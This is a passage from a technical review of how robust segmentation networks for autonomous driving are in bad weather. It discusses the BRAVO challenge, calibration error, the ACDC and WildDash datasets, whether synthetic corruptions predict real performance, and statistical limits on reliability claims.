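The BRAVO challenge compared such models with more specialised methods. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set with six parts: ACDC, real photographs of unusual objects on the road, and four sets of Cityscapes images altered with raindrops on the lens, light flares, inserted objects or random backgrounds. In the main track, entrants could use only Cityscapes as labelled training data. The scoring leaves out pixels that nobody could label, such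 as those in the brightest part of a flare.

The winning method is very simple. In *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*, Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024) added a single linear layer to DINOv2 as the decoder and trained the whole network on Cityscapes. DINOv2 divides the image into patches, here 16 by 16 pixels. The linear layer gives each patch a score for each of the 19 classes, and the program enlarges the result to full size. A pedestrian 50 metres away is 23 pixels wide, which is only about one and a half patches.

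The table gives mIoU averaged over all parts of the test except the photographs of unusual objects. The BRAVO index was the official score for the ranking.

| Backbone and decoder | mIoU | BRAVO index |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 giant, Mask2Former decoder | 78.2% | 64.5 |
| DINOv2 giant, linear | 77.6% | 76.1 |
| DINOv2 large, linear | 75.9% | 77.2 |
| DINOv2 base, linear | 71.7% | 75.5 |
| DINOv2 small, linear | 66.5% | 69.9 |
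| DeiT III small, linear | 44.9% | 54.1 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 67.4% | 47.1 |
| Mask2Former with Swin-B | 67.2% | 37.7 |
| DeepLabv3+ with ResNet-101 | 65.3% | 45.3 |

DeiT III and the small DINOv2 are the cleanest comparison. Both are small transformers with the same patch size and decoder, but DeiT III was trained only on ImageNet. DINOv2 scores 21.6 points higher. The two were also trained with different methods, so the number of training images may not explain the whole gap. DeiT III also scores 20 points below the convolutional DeepLabv3+, which is further evidence that transformers aren't automatically robust.

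Size matters as well as pretraining. The small DINOv2 doesn't beat SegFormer-B5, the largest SegFormer, and DINOv2's mIoU rises with every step from small to giant. The index peaks with the large version, so Vu and colleagues' claim that larger models show no clear benefit is true only of the index. Using patches of 8 by 8 pixels added 0.8 points to the large version's mIoU but quadrupled the number of patches.

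The index makes the winner's lead look larger than its advantage in labelling. It is the harmonic mean of two scores:

index = 2 · S · O / (S + O)

The index combines two scores, S and O. S combines mIoU with several measures of confidence, and O measures how well the network's confidence reveals objects outside its classes. The winner, the large DINOv2 with 8 by 8 patches, has an S of 69.8 and an O of 88.1, for an index of 77.9. It leads SegFormer-B5 by 31 points on the index but by only 9 in mIoU. Another entry has a similar S of 66.3, but its index is only 33.6 because its O is 22.5.

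DINOv2 had its largest lead on the photographs of unusual objects, where its best versions with a linear decoder scored almost 90 and the best rival scored 75. An entry called Model selection beat it on raindrops (76.4 against 73.9), flares (77.7 against 73.2) and random backgrounds. A large pretrained backbone is therefore a very good starting point, but not the best choice for every disturbance.

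Pretraining also complicates the definition of robustness as training on clean images and testing on corrupted ones, because the vast photo collections used for pretraining very likely include snowy roads and rainy windscreens. This exposure is an advantage for a car, but it makes it harder to interpret a test meant to show how a network handles unfamiliar conditions, since it is hard to tell which conditions are new to the network. The results are also from 2024 and may not hold for later backbones such as DINOv3.

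### Training against disturbances

A more direct remedy is to change the training images. The simplest way is to add random noise to some of them. Style augmentation replaces their textures with those of other pictures, so texture becomes a less reliable clue and the network has to use shape. Michaelis and colleagues found that style augmentation made object detectors considerably more robust.

Painting-by-Numbers applies the same idea to segmentation. It assigns each class a random colour, paints the label map in these colours and blends the result with the photograph. At equal weights, a grey road pixel (90, 90, 90) and a green class colour (0, 250, 0) blend to (45, 170, 45). Blending halves the contrast of the asphalt's grain and makes the border between road and sidewalk easier to see. The method helped most under noise, as expected from the texture explanation.

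The main objection to such remedies is that they can inflate a score if the training disturbances resemble those in the test. Kamann and Rother's list is vulnerable to this because 5 of its 19 corruptions are types of noise. DeepLabv3+ with Xception-71 averages 46.8% across all 19 corruptions and 27.3% across the five types of noise. If training with noise raised all five noise results to 60% and changed nothing else, the overall average would rise to 55.4%. The network would look much more robust, although it did no better in fog or snow.

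A network should still learn from noisy pictures if its car's camera produces them at dusk, but the resulting gain isn't evidence about disturbances outside the training. To get such evidence, a tester has to keep whole groups of corruptions out of the training, because training on Gaussian noise also prepares a network for shot noise. The same question of overlap between training and test corruptions applies to the gains that *Suppress and Diversify* reports on Cityscapes-C.

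The BRAVO challenge barred entrants from creating extra training images with generative models and listed the datasets they could use.

Its second track tested whether more labelled data helps. Entrants could train on up to seven datasets, including some from other countries and two with computer-generated images. The best index in this track was 62.6, well below the winner's 77.9 in the main track. Vu and colleagues call it surprising that the additional data brought no improvement. But the DINOv2 team isn't among the second track's published results, so the two scores come from different networks. Two other teams entered both tracks. One team's best index fell from 61.1 in the main track to 58.8 in the second. The other team used the same type of network in both, and its index rose only from 59.4 to 60.8 because its S rose from 46.1 to 52.3 while its O fell from 83.5 to 72.7. Training on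 a second dataset apparently made the network better at labelling streets but worse at detecting unknown objects.

### Calibration error

An error does less harm if the network assigns it low confidence, because the car can then slow down or rely more on another sensor. This requires the network to be calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The program sorts the pixels into groups by confidence and calculates

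ECE = Σ (n / N) · |accuracy − confidence|

Here n is the number of pixels in a group, N is the total number of pixels, and accuracy and confidence are averages over the group. The example has 1,000 pixels in two groups, and the network's confidence stays the same in fog.

| Group | Pixels | Confidence | Correct in clear air | Correct in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 600 | 95% | 90% | 60% |
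| Unsure | 400 | 60% | 50% | 30% |

In clear air, the ECE is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 10% = 7%. In fog, it is 0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 30% = 33%. A network that produces a poor label map can still have a low ECE. If it labels half of the pixels correctly and gives every pixel 50% confidence, its ECE is zero.

De Jorge and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of their networks on Cityscapes, IDD and ACDC. For all the networks, old and new, ECE was about 40 times higher on ACDC than on Cityscapes. The factor is so large partly because the error on Cityscapes is so small, but an ECE of 0.5% would still become 20%. The newer networks were more robust than the older ones but no better calibrated. Poor calibration also undermines methods that estimate a network's accuracy from its own probabilities.

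De Jorge and colleagues then tried to repair the calibration. The standard method, temperature scaling, divides all class scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. If two classes have scores of 4 and 2, the first gets a probability of 88%. With T = 2, the scores become 2 and 1 and the probability drops to 73%, but the label stays the same. They chose T using labelled images from some of the Cityscapes validation cities, which they had set aside. This T improved calibration on Cityscapes but made little difference on IDD and ACDC. Sorting the images into 16 groups with a separate T for each didn't help much either, unless the groups included images from the new conditions.

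Local temperature scaling worked better. It trains a small extra network to choose a T for each pixel, based on the image and the class scores. Even when trained only on Cityscapes, this network clearly reduced the ECE on ACDC, and for some models it did better than a single T chosen on ACDC images. Adding IDD and ACDC images to its training data reduced the ECE on ACDC further but increased it on Cityscapes.

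### Do newer networks know when they are wrong?

Inexact confidence percentages may still be good enough for a car if wrong pixels get lower confidence than correct ones. De Jorge and colleagues tested this by ranking pixels by confidence. The older networks separated wrong pixels from correct ones better than the newer networks did on Cityscapes, but worse on ACDC. So although the newer networks' percentages are about as unreliable as the older ones' under strong shift, their confidence rankings are more useful to a car.

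Recognising that a whole image is unusual is a different task, which De Jorge and colleagues tested by averaging the confidence over all pixels and checking whether it was lower on IDD and ACDC than on Cityscapes. A small ResNet-18 did best, and more accurate networks tended to do worse. That may be a side effect of robustness, since a network that segments rainy images well should lose less confidence on them.

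The BRAVO results add newer networks and artificial disturbances. The last column of the table gives the share of wrongly classified pixels that pass a confidence threshold set so that 95% of correctly classified pixels pass. All values are averages over the same parts of the test as before.

| Network | mIoU | ECE | Wrong pixels that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 giant, linear | 77.6% | 1.8% | 37.6% |
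| DINOv2 giant, Mask2Former decoder | 78.2% | 5.0% | 63.6% |
| DINOv2 small, linear | 66.5% | 2.5% | 44.3% |
| DeiT III small, linear | 44.9% | 1.7% | 54.2% |
| Ensemble of three networks | 73.9% | 52.7% | 34.7% |
| SegFormer-B5 | 67.4% | 30.7% | 71.9% |
| Mask2Former with Swin-B | 67.2% | 55.1% | 82.8% |

The small DINOv2 and SegFormer-B5 are about equally accurate, but DINOv2 is far better calibrated and lets fewer wrong pixels through. DeiT III has an equally low ECE, so pretraining is not the obvious reason for DINOv2's. Kerssies and colleagues used no calibration method and write that the cause needs further investigation. The decoder evidently plays a part. With the Mask2Former decoder, the giant DINOv2 gains 0.6 points of mIoU, but the share of wrong pixels it lets through rises from 38% to 64%.

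The ensemble averages the probabilities of three networks. It has one of the worst values for ECE and the best for wrong pixels that pass, so its confidence is useful for ranking pixels but poorly calibrated. Entrants could submit any confidence score, and one team used a score that was not meant to be a probability. A high ECE in this challenge may therefore reflect the choice of score as much as the network.

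Even the best networks in the table let more than a third of their errors through, and these could include whole pedestrians.

Like pixel accuracy, the ECE averages over all pixels, so rare classes have little effect on it. If people make up 1% of the pixels and the network overstates its confidence there by 50 percentage points, this adds at most half a percentage point to the ECE. A network with an ECE of 1.8% can therefore still be badly overconfident about pedestrians. To rule this out, a tester has to calculate the ECE separately for each class.

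## Whether synthetic tests predict performance in real bad weather

Testers can check a synthetic test by running the same networks on photographs of real fog, rain, snow and darkness. If the networks that do best on altered Cityscapes images also do best on these photographs, the altered images are good enough for choosing between networks. Predicting how much performance a network would lose in a snowstorm is harder, because the loss on altered images must also be about as large as the loss on real ones.

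### How ACDC handles what nobody can see

Most of these comparisons use real photographs from *ACDC*, by Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021). They filmed for several days in Switzerland, mostly in towns, with a GoPro camera on a car. Each drive had one kind of bad condition, and they kept only the stretches where it was intense. From these they chose 1,000 images each of fog, rain and snow and 1,006 of night, at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart. They also drove every route again in clear daylight and used GPS to match each image with a clear view of the same place.

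Annotators labelled each image in two stages. They first used only the bad-weather image and left blank any pixel they could not label with certainty. They then used the clear image and the original video to fill in gaps and correct mistakes. If snow hides a kerb, for example, the clear image shows where the sidewalk begins. A mask marks every pixel whose label changed between the stages as "invalid", meaning that a person could not identify it from the bad-weather image alone. Pixels that stayed unclear have no label and don't count. Labelling took 3.3 hours per image, twice as long as for Cityscapes, and about 13,000 hours in total.

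Ordinary mIoU includes the invalid pixels, so a network can lose points for missing a kerb that no person could see. Synthetic tests with inherited labels have the same problem, but the two kinds of test differ for hidden people and vehicles. A clear image from another day cannot show a pedestrian who was there only in the fog. If the video doesn't show the pedestrian either, ACDC has no "person" label at that spot, whereas a synthetic fog image keeps the inherited label.

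Sakaridis and colleagues also propose a score that rewards low confidence on invalid pixels and high confidence elsewhere. On the night images, a DeepLabv3+ trained on such images scores 59.1% with its own confidence values, 59.2% with full confidence everywhere, and 67.1% with the true mask of invalid pixels as its confidence. Its own confidence values are evidently of little use for identifying invalid pixels.

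### WildDash and its hazard tags

ACDC covers four conditions chosen in advance. *WildDash*, a 2018 dataset by Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, is based on a list of more than 1,000 things that can go wrong when a computer interprets an image. They removed the irrelevant entries, such as most effects that only appear over time, and sorted the rest into ten groups of hazards. Then they searched dashcam videos on YouTube for street scenes from around the world that showed these hazards. They selected 70 images for a public set and 141 for a hidden test set, and rated the severity of every hazard in each image as none, low or high.

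The hidden set also contains 15 images, including an aquarium and an upside-down street, for which marking the output as invalid counts as correct.

The impact values that Zendel and colleagues report for each hazard follow this formula:

impact = 1 − (lower mIoU of low and high) / (higher mIoU of none and low)

An impact of 0.47 means that the hazard reduces the network's score by 47%. The table gives results for a convolutional network trained on 20,000 street photographs from Mapillary Vistas, another worldwide dataset.

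| Hazard | None | Low | High | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure, including glare | 32.2% | 23.5% | 17.0% | 0.47 |
| Underexposure, including night | 31.5% | 31.0% | 20.8% | 0.34 |
| The car's own bonnet in view | 32.9% | 27.8% | 22.4% | 0.32 |
| Dirt, drops or reflections on the windscreen | 31.8% | 28.5% | 27.8% | 0.12 |
| Blur | 31.0% | 28.6% | 32.8% | 0.08 |
| Particles (fog, rain, snow) | 30.2% | 29.3% | 29.3% | 0.03 |

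Glare reduces segmentation performance the most, and none of the 15 standard corruption functions simulates it. The tiny effect of fog, rain and snow is hard to believe. Zendel and colleagues attribute it to grouping slight snowfall with fog and heavy rain, and they planned to split the group.

The comparison is also weak because the images with and without a hazard show different streets. The network did better on strongly blurred images than on sharp ones, presumably because the blurred ones showed easier scenes. Blur still gets an impact of 0.08 because the formula can never give a negative value. With 141 images spread over three severities, a few difficult streets can easily shift a result.

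WildDash gives clearer evidence about the effect of training data, though from networks that are now long outdated. A network trained on Cityscapes scored 63.8% on Cityscapes and 15.4% on the hidden WildDash images. The same design trained on a similar number of Mapillary images scored 27.4% on WildDash, so the variety of the training images made a large difference.

### Newer photographs and current ACDC scores

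Newer datasets add sensors or match clear and bad-weather images more closely. *MUSES* (2024) has 2,500 samples with camera, lidar, radar and event-camera data, a clear-weather image for each, and maps of how difficult each region is to interpret. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) uses a dataset recorded by a car with five cameras. The dataset covers 25 combinations of route and condition, but it is for object detection. *A Robust Semantic Segmentation Pipeline for the CVPR 2026 8th UG2+ Challenge* (2026) describes WeatherProof, which has over 174,000 images, paired to show nearly the same scene in clear and bad weather. On this dataset, training on clear images alone gave an mIoU of 69%, and adding the bad-weather images raised it to 79%. WeatherProof's ten classes include road and building but no people or vehicles, which limits its use for driving.

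ACDC is still in use, but many recent scores on it come from networks that trained on ACDC images. *ICM* (2026) combines a DINOv3 backbone with a new training method and improves on earlier methods by more than 1.9 points on the ACDC test images. It is one of a group of methods that train on labelled Cityscapes images and unlabelled ACDC images. *LiDSeg* (2026), which reports results on both Foggy Cityscapes and ACDC, also fine-tunes its networks on ACDC. Such scores measure how well a network can prepare for the weather and camera in ACDC. Testers need networks that have not trained on ACDC at all to find out whether a synthetic test predicts failures in unfamiliar conditions.

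### The size of the loss

In 2021, Sakaridis and colleagues tested five mainly convolutional segmentation networks trained only on Cityscapes. The table compares their average mIoU with results from two synthetic tests of similar networks, one using the corruption functions in Kamann and Rother's benchmark and the other using the edited photographs in Cityscape-Adverse.

| Condition | Corruption functions, 12 networks | Edited photographs, 3 networks | Real photographs, 5 networks |
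|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 49.9% | 68.2% | 39.7% |
| Rain | Not tested | 64.1% | 46.7% |
| Snow | 13.2% | 26.5% | 38.8% |
| Night | Not tested | 55.8% | 24.8% |

The networks differ between the columns, so small gaps aren't meaningful, but several gaps are large. Real snow is much less damaging than either kind of synthetic snow. Real night is the worst of the four conditions, and the networks keep more than twice as much of their performance in generated night as in real night. A carmaker that relied on these synthetic tests would therefore overestimate the risk from snow and underestimate the risk from darkness.

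Some of the loss on ACDC comes from the change of camera and location rather than from weather. ACDC was filmed in Switzerland with a GoPro, while Cityscapes was filmed with a different camera and mostly in other countries. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained DeepLabv3+ only on ACDC's night images, it scored 58.5% in fog, compared with 45.7% for the version trained on Cityscapes. Night and fog look very different, so much of this gain probably came from learning the GoPro's colours and the look of Swiss roads. Testing the networks on the matching clear images too would separate the effect of weather from that of camera and location, but those images would need labels.

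### Do the rankings agree?

A synthetic test that gets the size of the loss wrong can still rank networks correctly. Agnihotri and colleagues tested this with networks trained on Cityscapes. They ran each one on the 15 standard corruptions at severity 3 and on ACDC, then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores:

r = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ (x − x̄)² · Σ (y − ȳ)²)

Here x is a network's mIoU on the synthetic images, y is its mIoU on the real ones, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all networks. The value is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relation.

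The first column of numbers in the table comes from the study. The second is 1 − r², the share of the variance in real scores that the synthetic scores don't explain. The last is an estimate of how often the synthetic test would pick the better of two randomly chosen networks, compared with 50% for guessing. It is calculated as 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which assumes the scores are normally distributed.

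| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | Unexplained | Correct picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 42% | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 25% | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 54% | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 88% | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 93% | 59% |

The worst result under any corruption correlates slightly better with performance on ACDC than the average does. But the synthetic test would choose the wrong network in almost a quarter of random pairs, so Agnihotri and colleagues go too far in concluding that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones. Many of those pairs also differ widely in performance, while a developer usually has to choose between two close candidates, where mistakes are more likely.

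The low value for night is unsurprising because the brightness function adds light to every pixel, which simulates an overexposed day. Real night images are darker, with noise in the dark areas and small, very bright lamps. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* applies a low-light function to object detectors, but not in its segmentation tests. None of the 15 functions simulates rain, either.

Oddly, synthetic frost predicts performance in real fog better than synthetic fog does. Synthetic fog probably falls short because its function spreads a random cloud over the picture regardless of distance. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and fog may be moderately similar for networks. But 15 corruptions and four real conditions make 60 possible pairs, so some unexpected matches will occur by chance. The frost result needs confirming on other networks.

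Scores on synthetic snow best predict performance in the real condition, even though Agnihotri and colleagues point out that synthetic snow looks different from real snow to a person. The test may measure only how robust a network is in general. If its scores predicted performance at night or in rain just as well, the high correlation would be little evidence that the test captures the effects of snow in particular.

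### Networks that resemble each other

The study lists 26 combinations of backbone and architecture for Cityscapes, including six versions of SegFormer, five versions of InternImage, and eleven networks with a ResNet backbone. If 26 independent networks gave a correlation of 0.349, the true value could plausibly lie between about −0.04 and 0.65. For a correlation of 0.759, the range would be 0.53 to 0.89. The real ranges are wider because networks in the same family share much of their design and often their training, so they provide less information than as many unrelated ones.

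Including a few weak networks can also be enough to produce a high correlation. Suppose four good networks score 60, 61, 62 and 63% on the synthetic images and 40, 38, 41 and 39% on the real ones. The correlation is zero, so the synthetic test is useless for choosing among them. Adding an old network that scores 30% on the synthetic images and 15% on the real ones raises the correlation to 0.99, but the test is no better at choosing among the four good ones. The study includes a UNet, a design from 2015, alongside networks from 2023. Recalculating the correlation with each family of networks left out in turn would show how much it depends on such contrasts between old and new designs.

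### The missing baseline

Better networks tend to score higher on every test, so part of the agreement may come from ordinary accuracy. Suppose clean mIoU has a correlation of 0.8 with the corruption scores and also with the ACDC scores. The two would then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 even if corruption tests contained no other information about bad weather. To remove this effect, a tester can calculate the partial correlation:

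(0.759 − 0.64) / √((1 − 0.8²) · (1 − 0.8²)) = 0.33

The values of 0.8 are invented, because Agnihotri and colleagues don't report how well clean accuracy alone predicts the ACDC scores. Without that baseline, we can't tell what the corruption test adds. Testing all 15 corruptions takes 7,500 images, compared with 500 for a clean test.

Clean accuracy can be badly misleading. HRNet trained on Cityscapes scored 80.4% on that dataset but only 35.3% on ACDC, behind RefineNet at 43.7%. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained both models on ACDC, HRNet scored 75.0% and RefineNet 65.3%. They suspect that HRNet had overfitted to Cityscapes. A corruption test would be valuable if it could reveal such cases in advance.

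### What Agnihotri and colleagues claim

Agnihotri and colleagues could reply that many of these objections don't address their claim, which is that synthetic corruptions are reliable for "relative analysis", meaning comparisons between networks. A wrong estimate of how much performance a network loses in snow doesn't contradict that. They also say that individual corruptions are not universally reliable, name fog and brightness as failures, and acknowledge that they did not compare severities.

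This narrower claim is reasonable, because an average over many corruptions can help identify fragile networks before anyone spends money on real recordings. But the same paper also makes the much stronger claim that researchers no longer need to collect such images outdoors. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* repeats this claim and even cites the weak correlations for fog and brightness as support. A correlation of only 0.270 is a reason to collect real images at night.

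### Generated images as predictors

Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation: Can We Use Synthetic Data?*, included clean accuracy as a baseline and replaced the corruption functions with a generative model. They trained an addition to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to generate street scenes that match Cityscapes label maps. Then they gave it the label maps of the validation images and a caption ending in "in fog", "in snow" or another condition. The model generates the whole scene from the labels instead of editing a photograph.

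They took 40 networks trained only on Cityscapes and ran them on these images, on ACDC and on IDD, the dataset of Indian streets. The table gives the correlation between scores on the synthetic images and scores on the real ones. SDXL is a larger version of the generator, and TSIT is an older generator trained on real bad-weather images.

| Images used for the prediction | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | India |
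|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| SDXL | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| TSIT | – | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.83 | – |
| Distance-based fog on photographs | 0.82 | – | – | – | – |

Comparison with the clean-image baseline matters most for fog. The networks' performance on unaltered Cityscapes images has a correlation of 0.78 with their performance in real fog, compared with only 0.70 for images with the standard corruptions. With 40 networks, this gap could be due to chance, but the standard corruptions did not improve the prediction. The default generator didn't predict better than the clean images either. The distance-based fog did slightly better than the clean images, and SDXL did clearly better.

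At night, scores on clean images predict real performance poorly. Their correlation with it is less than half that of scores on generated images. A good synthetic test is therefore most useful at night, but the brightness function fails there.

The correlation of 0.70 for fog is twice the 0.349 that Agnihotri and colleagues found for nominally the same comparison. The two studies used different networks and perhaps different severities. The correlation depends on more than the type of corruption, so neither value will necessarily hold for a new set of networks.

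Loiseau and colleagues also measured how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones, using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of image features. Lower values mean a closer resemblance. For snow, the distance was 164.5 for the default generator, 194.8 for unaltered Cityscapes images, 210.7 for the standard corruption and 225.6 for TSIT. By this measure, the standard corruption, which adds snow by formula, makes the images less like real snow than they were unaltered. TSIT's images are further still from real snow, yet they predict the ranking almost as well as the default generator's. Realism is evidently not a reliable guide to how well synthetic images predict performance, so a tester has to check the prediction itself.

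About 500 generated images were enough for a stable result. Loiseau and colleagues also used the generated images to adjust the networks' confidence by temperature scaling. This reduced the calibration error on the real images for at least 90% of the networks in each of the four ACDC conditions and for 72.5% on Indian streets. Using real images from the same conditions for the scaling worked better.

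Predictions for single classes are much less reliable than those for mIoU. The table gives some of the correlations.

| Class | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Person | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Rider | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Traffic sign | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Pole | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.75 |

A developer who wants the network that best recognises cyclists in fog would learn little from this test. The test's weakness may come partly from the real images, since a class with few examples has an unstable IoU. The generator may also render small objects badly. By default it works at 512 by 512 pixels, half the resolution of Cityscapes, so a pedestrian at 50 metres is only about 12 pixels wide.

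Loiseau and colleagues present generated tests as a first step to filter out fragile networks before full validation with real data. They used no real bad-weather images to train their addition to Stable Diffusion, but Stable Diffusion itself had already been trained on a huge collection of pictures that very likely included snowy streets. The generator may do worse on conditions that people rarely photograph, and there would be no real images to check its output against.

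### Designing a better validation study

A better study would measure how thick the fog was. *FogDrive* (2026) points out that ACDC's roughly 1,000 fog images are uncalibrated, so they can't be matched to a severity of synthetic fog. *FogDrive* provides 132,996 simulated frames with a clear reference and three fog densities of known visibility. Using the same design with real cameras would be slower, but a fixed camera at a junction could record the same street on many days while an instrument beside it measured visibility. Testers could then compare the network's loss at a visibility of 150 metres with its loss in synthetic fog of the same density.

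The clear recordings should come from the same camera and also be labeled. Subtracting the loss on the clear images from the loss on the bad-weather images would leave the part due to the weather.

The researchers should choose the corruptions and severities before they look at the real-weather results, and publish the correlation between scores under each corruption and scores in each real condition. This would show whether synthetic snow predicts performance in real snow in particular or in bad weather in general. They should also report how well accuracy on clean images predicts the same real-weather scores. They should test networks from many families, including vision foundation models such as DINOv2, which is missing from both correlation studies.

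To test whether synthetic scores predict the size of performance losses and not just rankings, researchers could fit a line from synthetic to real scores on some families and use it to predict the real scores of the others. The prediction error in percentage points would be more useful than a correlation. For example, if the real scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, a correlation of 0.759 still leaves a typical error of about 5 points.

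A study can make the same comparison for missed pedestrians. If a network misses 1 in 100 people within 25 metres in synthetic fog, the study should report what fraction it misses within that distance in real fog of the same density.

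## From a test score to a claim about reliability on the road

To estimate how often its cars will fail, a carmaker needs more than a correct measurement of the network's failure rate in real fog. The estimate also depends on how often the cars drive in fog, how many images the test contained, and what the rest of the driving system does with a bad label map. Conditions that nobody thought to test matter too.

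### How often each condition occurs

The failure rate on the road is an average over conditions, weighted by how common each one is:

P(failure) = Σ P(c) · P(failure | c)

P(c) is the share of driving done in condition c, and P(failure | c) is the failure rate in that condition. Benchmarks usually give all conditions equal weight. ACDC, for example, has about as many images of fog as of night, although most cars are driven far more at night than in fog.

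The table uses invented numbers to show how this can mislead. An image counts as a failure if the network misses a pedestrian within 25 metres.

| Condition | Failures, network A | Failures, network B | Share of benchmark | Share of commute | Share of night deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.4% | 0.1% | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| Rain | 1.0% | 1.2% | 25% | 10% | 15% |
| Night | 1.4% | 1.9% | 25% | 9% | 60% |
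| Fog | 2.0% | 4.0% | 25% | 1% | 5% |

Network A has a lower average failure rate on the benchmark than network B, 1.2% against 1.8%. On the commute, B fails less often than A, on 0.41% of images against 0.57%, because it makes very few errors in clear daylight. On the night deliveries, A fails on 1.2% of images and B on 1.5%.

Weather records alone are not enough to find the right weights. If the failure is a missed pedestrian, the weights depend on how often the car meets pedestrians in each condition, and fewer people may be out on a rainy night. Conditions also combine, so fog on an unlit road needs its own failure rate. The failure rates are also uncertain, since scores on synthetic fog correlate only loosely with scores on ACDC's real fog.

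A carmaker can change the weights by restricting where and when the system drives. If network B's car hands over to a driver in 90% of foggy stretches, fog adds 0.004 percentage points to the commute's failure rate instead of 0.04. But this works only if the car recognises the fog.

### What 500 images can prove

If a network fails on a share p of all images, the chance that it passes n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

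p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The bound for 500 images is about 0.6%. A camera that takes 30 frames per second records 108,000 frames an hour, so a network that passed all 500 images could still fail on about 650 frames per hour of driving. The true number may be much lower.

Lowering the bound to one bad frame per hour would require testing about 324,000 independent images with no failures. At the Cityscapes rate of an hour and a half per image, one person working full time would need roughly 240 years to label them.

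The 37,500 images in Cityscapes-C are corrupted copies of 500 street scenes from three German cities, so they test a model on no more scenes than the original images do. Robustness certificates have the same limit, because they cover only small changes to the test images.

The calculation also assumes that the images are a random sample of the driving that the claim covers. A bound calculated from images of German streets in daylight does not apply to night driving in New York, even if the tester adds more images from the same source.

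### Frames that fail together

Video looks like a cheap way to get more images. But at 50 km/h a car moves less than half a metre between frames, so a network that labels one frame correctly will probably label the next one correctly too. A common correction estimates how many independent images a set of clips is worth:

n(effective) = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per clip, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same clip. With 100 clips of 30 frames each and a ρ of 0.9, the 3,000 frames provide as much information as about 111 independent images. If the network passes them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 2.7%, compared with 0.1% if all the frames were independent.

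The same dependence affects what the failures do to the car. The cause of a failure usually lasts longer than one frame. A smear on the windscreen stays there, and in the Sydney lidar study the network failed mainly in particular places, such as under trees. Several bad frames in a row are therefore more common than they would be if failures were independent. If 0.6% of frames failed independently, three bad frames in a row would begin about once in 43 hours of driving.

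Whether clustering makes things better or worse depends on how long the clusters are. If the 650 bad frames are scattered over the hour, the car gets 650 errors, each lasting a thirtieth of a second. If they come in ten blocks of 65 frames, it gets only ten errors, but each lasts more than two seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 30 metres.

### From a label map to a manoeuvre

The rest of the driving system can compensate for isolated errors. For example, a tracker might report a pedestrian whenever the network found the person in at least three of the last five frames. If the network misses the pedestrian in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the tracker fails to report the pedestrian only 0.9% of the time. But if the network misses the pedestrian for two seconds straight, the tracker does too.

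Other sensors can also fill gaps, although camera and lidar detectors tend to miss the same objects.

But the system can also make errors worse. When a slightly wrong output moves the car a little to the left, the next image shows the street from a less familiar angle, which may lead to a larger error. A test on recorded images can't detect this, because the network's output doesn't affect the next image.

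To find out how much this matters, the two studies below compared tests on recorded images (offline tests) with tests in which the network steers. Both used networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering angle, so their results are only indirect evidence about segmentation, where a planner comes between the label map and the steering.

### Three steering networks in a simulator

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, tested three such networks in 90 simulated scenarios that varied in road, traffic and weather. In the offline test, a program compared the network's steering angle for each image with the correct angle, and the network passed if the average error was below 2.5 degrees. In the driving test, the network steered the simulated car and passed if the car stayed within about one metre of the centre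 of its lane.

The researchers chose 2.5 degrees to match the one-metre limit. At 30 km/h, a steady error of that size moves the car about a metre sideways in 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of how long a driver takes to react.

| Network | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed driving only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

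The two tests disagreed in 46% to 63% of the scenarios, nearly always because the offline result was too optimistic. In one scenario, the steering error was below 1 degree in every image, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre as the small errors added up.

A failed offline test was a reliable warning, since 74 of the 76 scenarios that failed offline also failed on the simulated road. A pass was little evidence that the network would drive without failure. Across the three networks, 77% of the scenarios that passed offline ended in a driving failure, only slightly below the 83% rate for all scenarios.

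Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for types of scenario in which the offline test could replace the driving test. They found no rule that predicted agreement between the two tests with a probability above 71%.

The size of the disagreement depends partly on which offline score is used. The average absolute error can be the same for a network that errs equally to both sides and one that always pulls to the left, but only the second will steadily drift out of its lane. A score that kept the direction of the errors might have predicted the driving results better. The networks were also weak and are now long outdated.

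### Seventy-two disturbances on a real car

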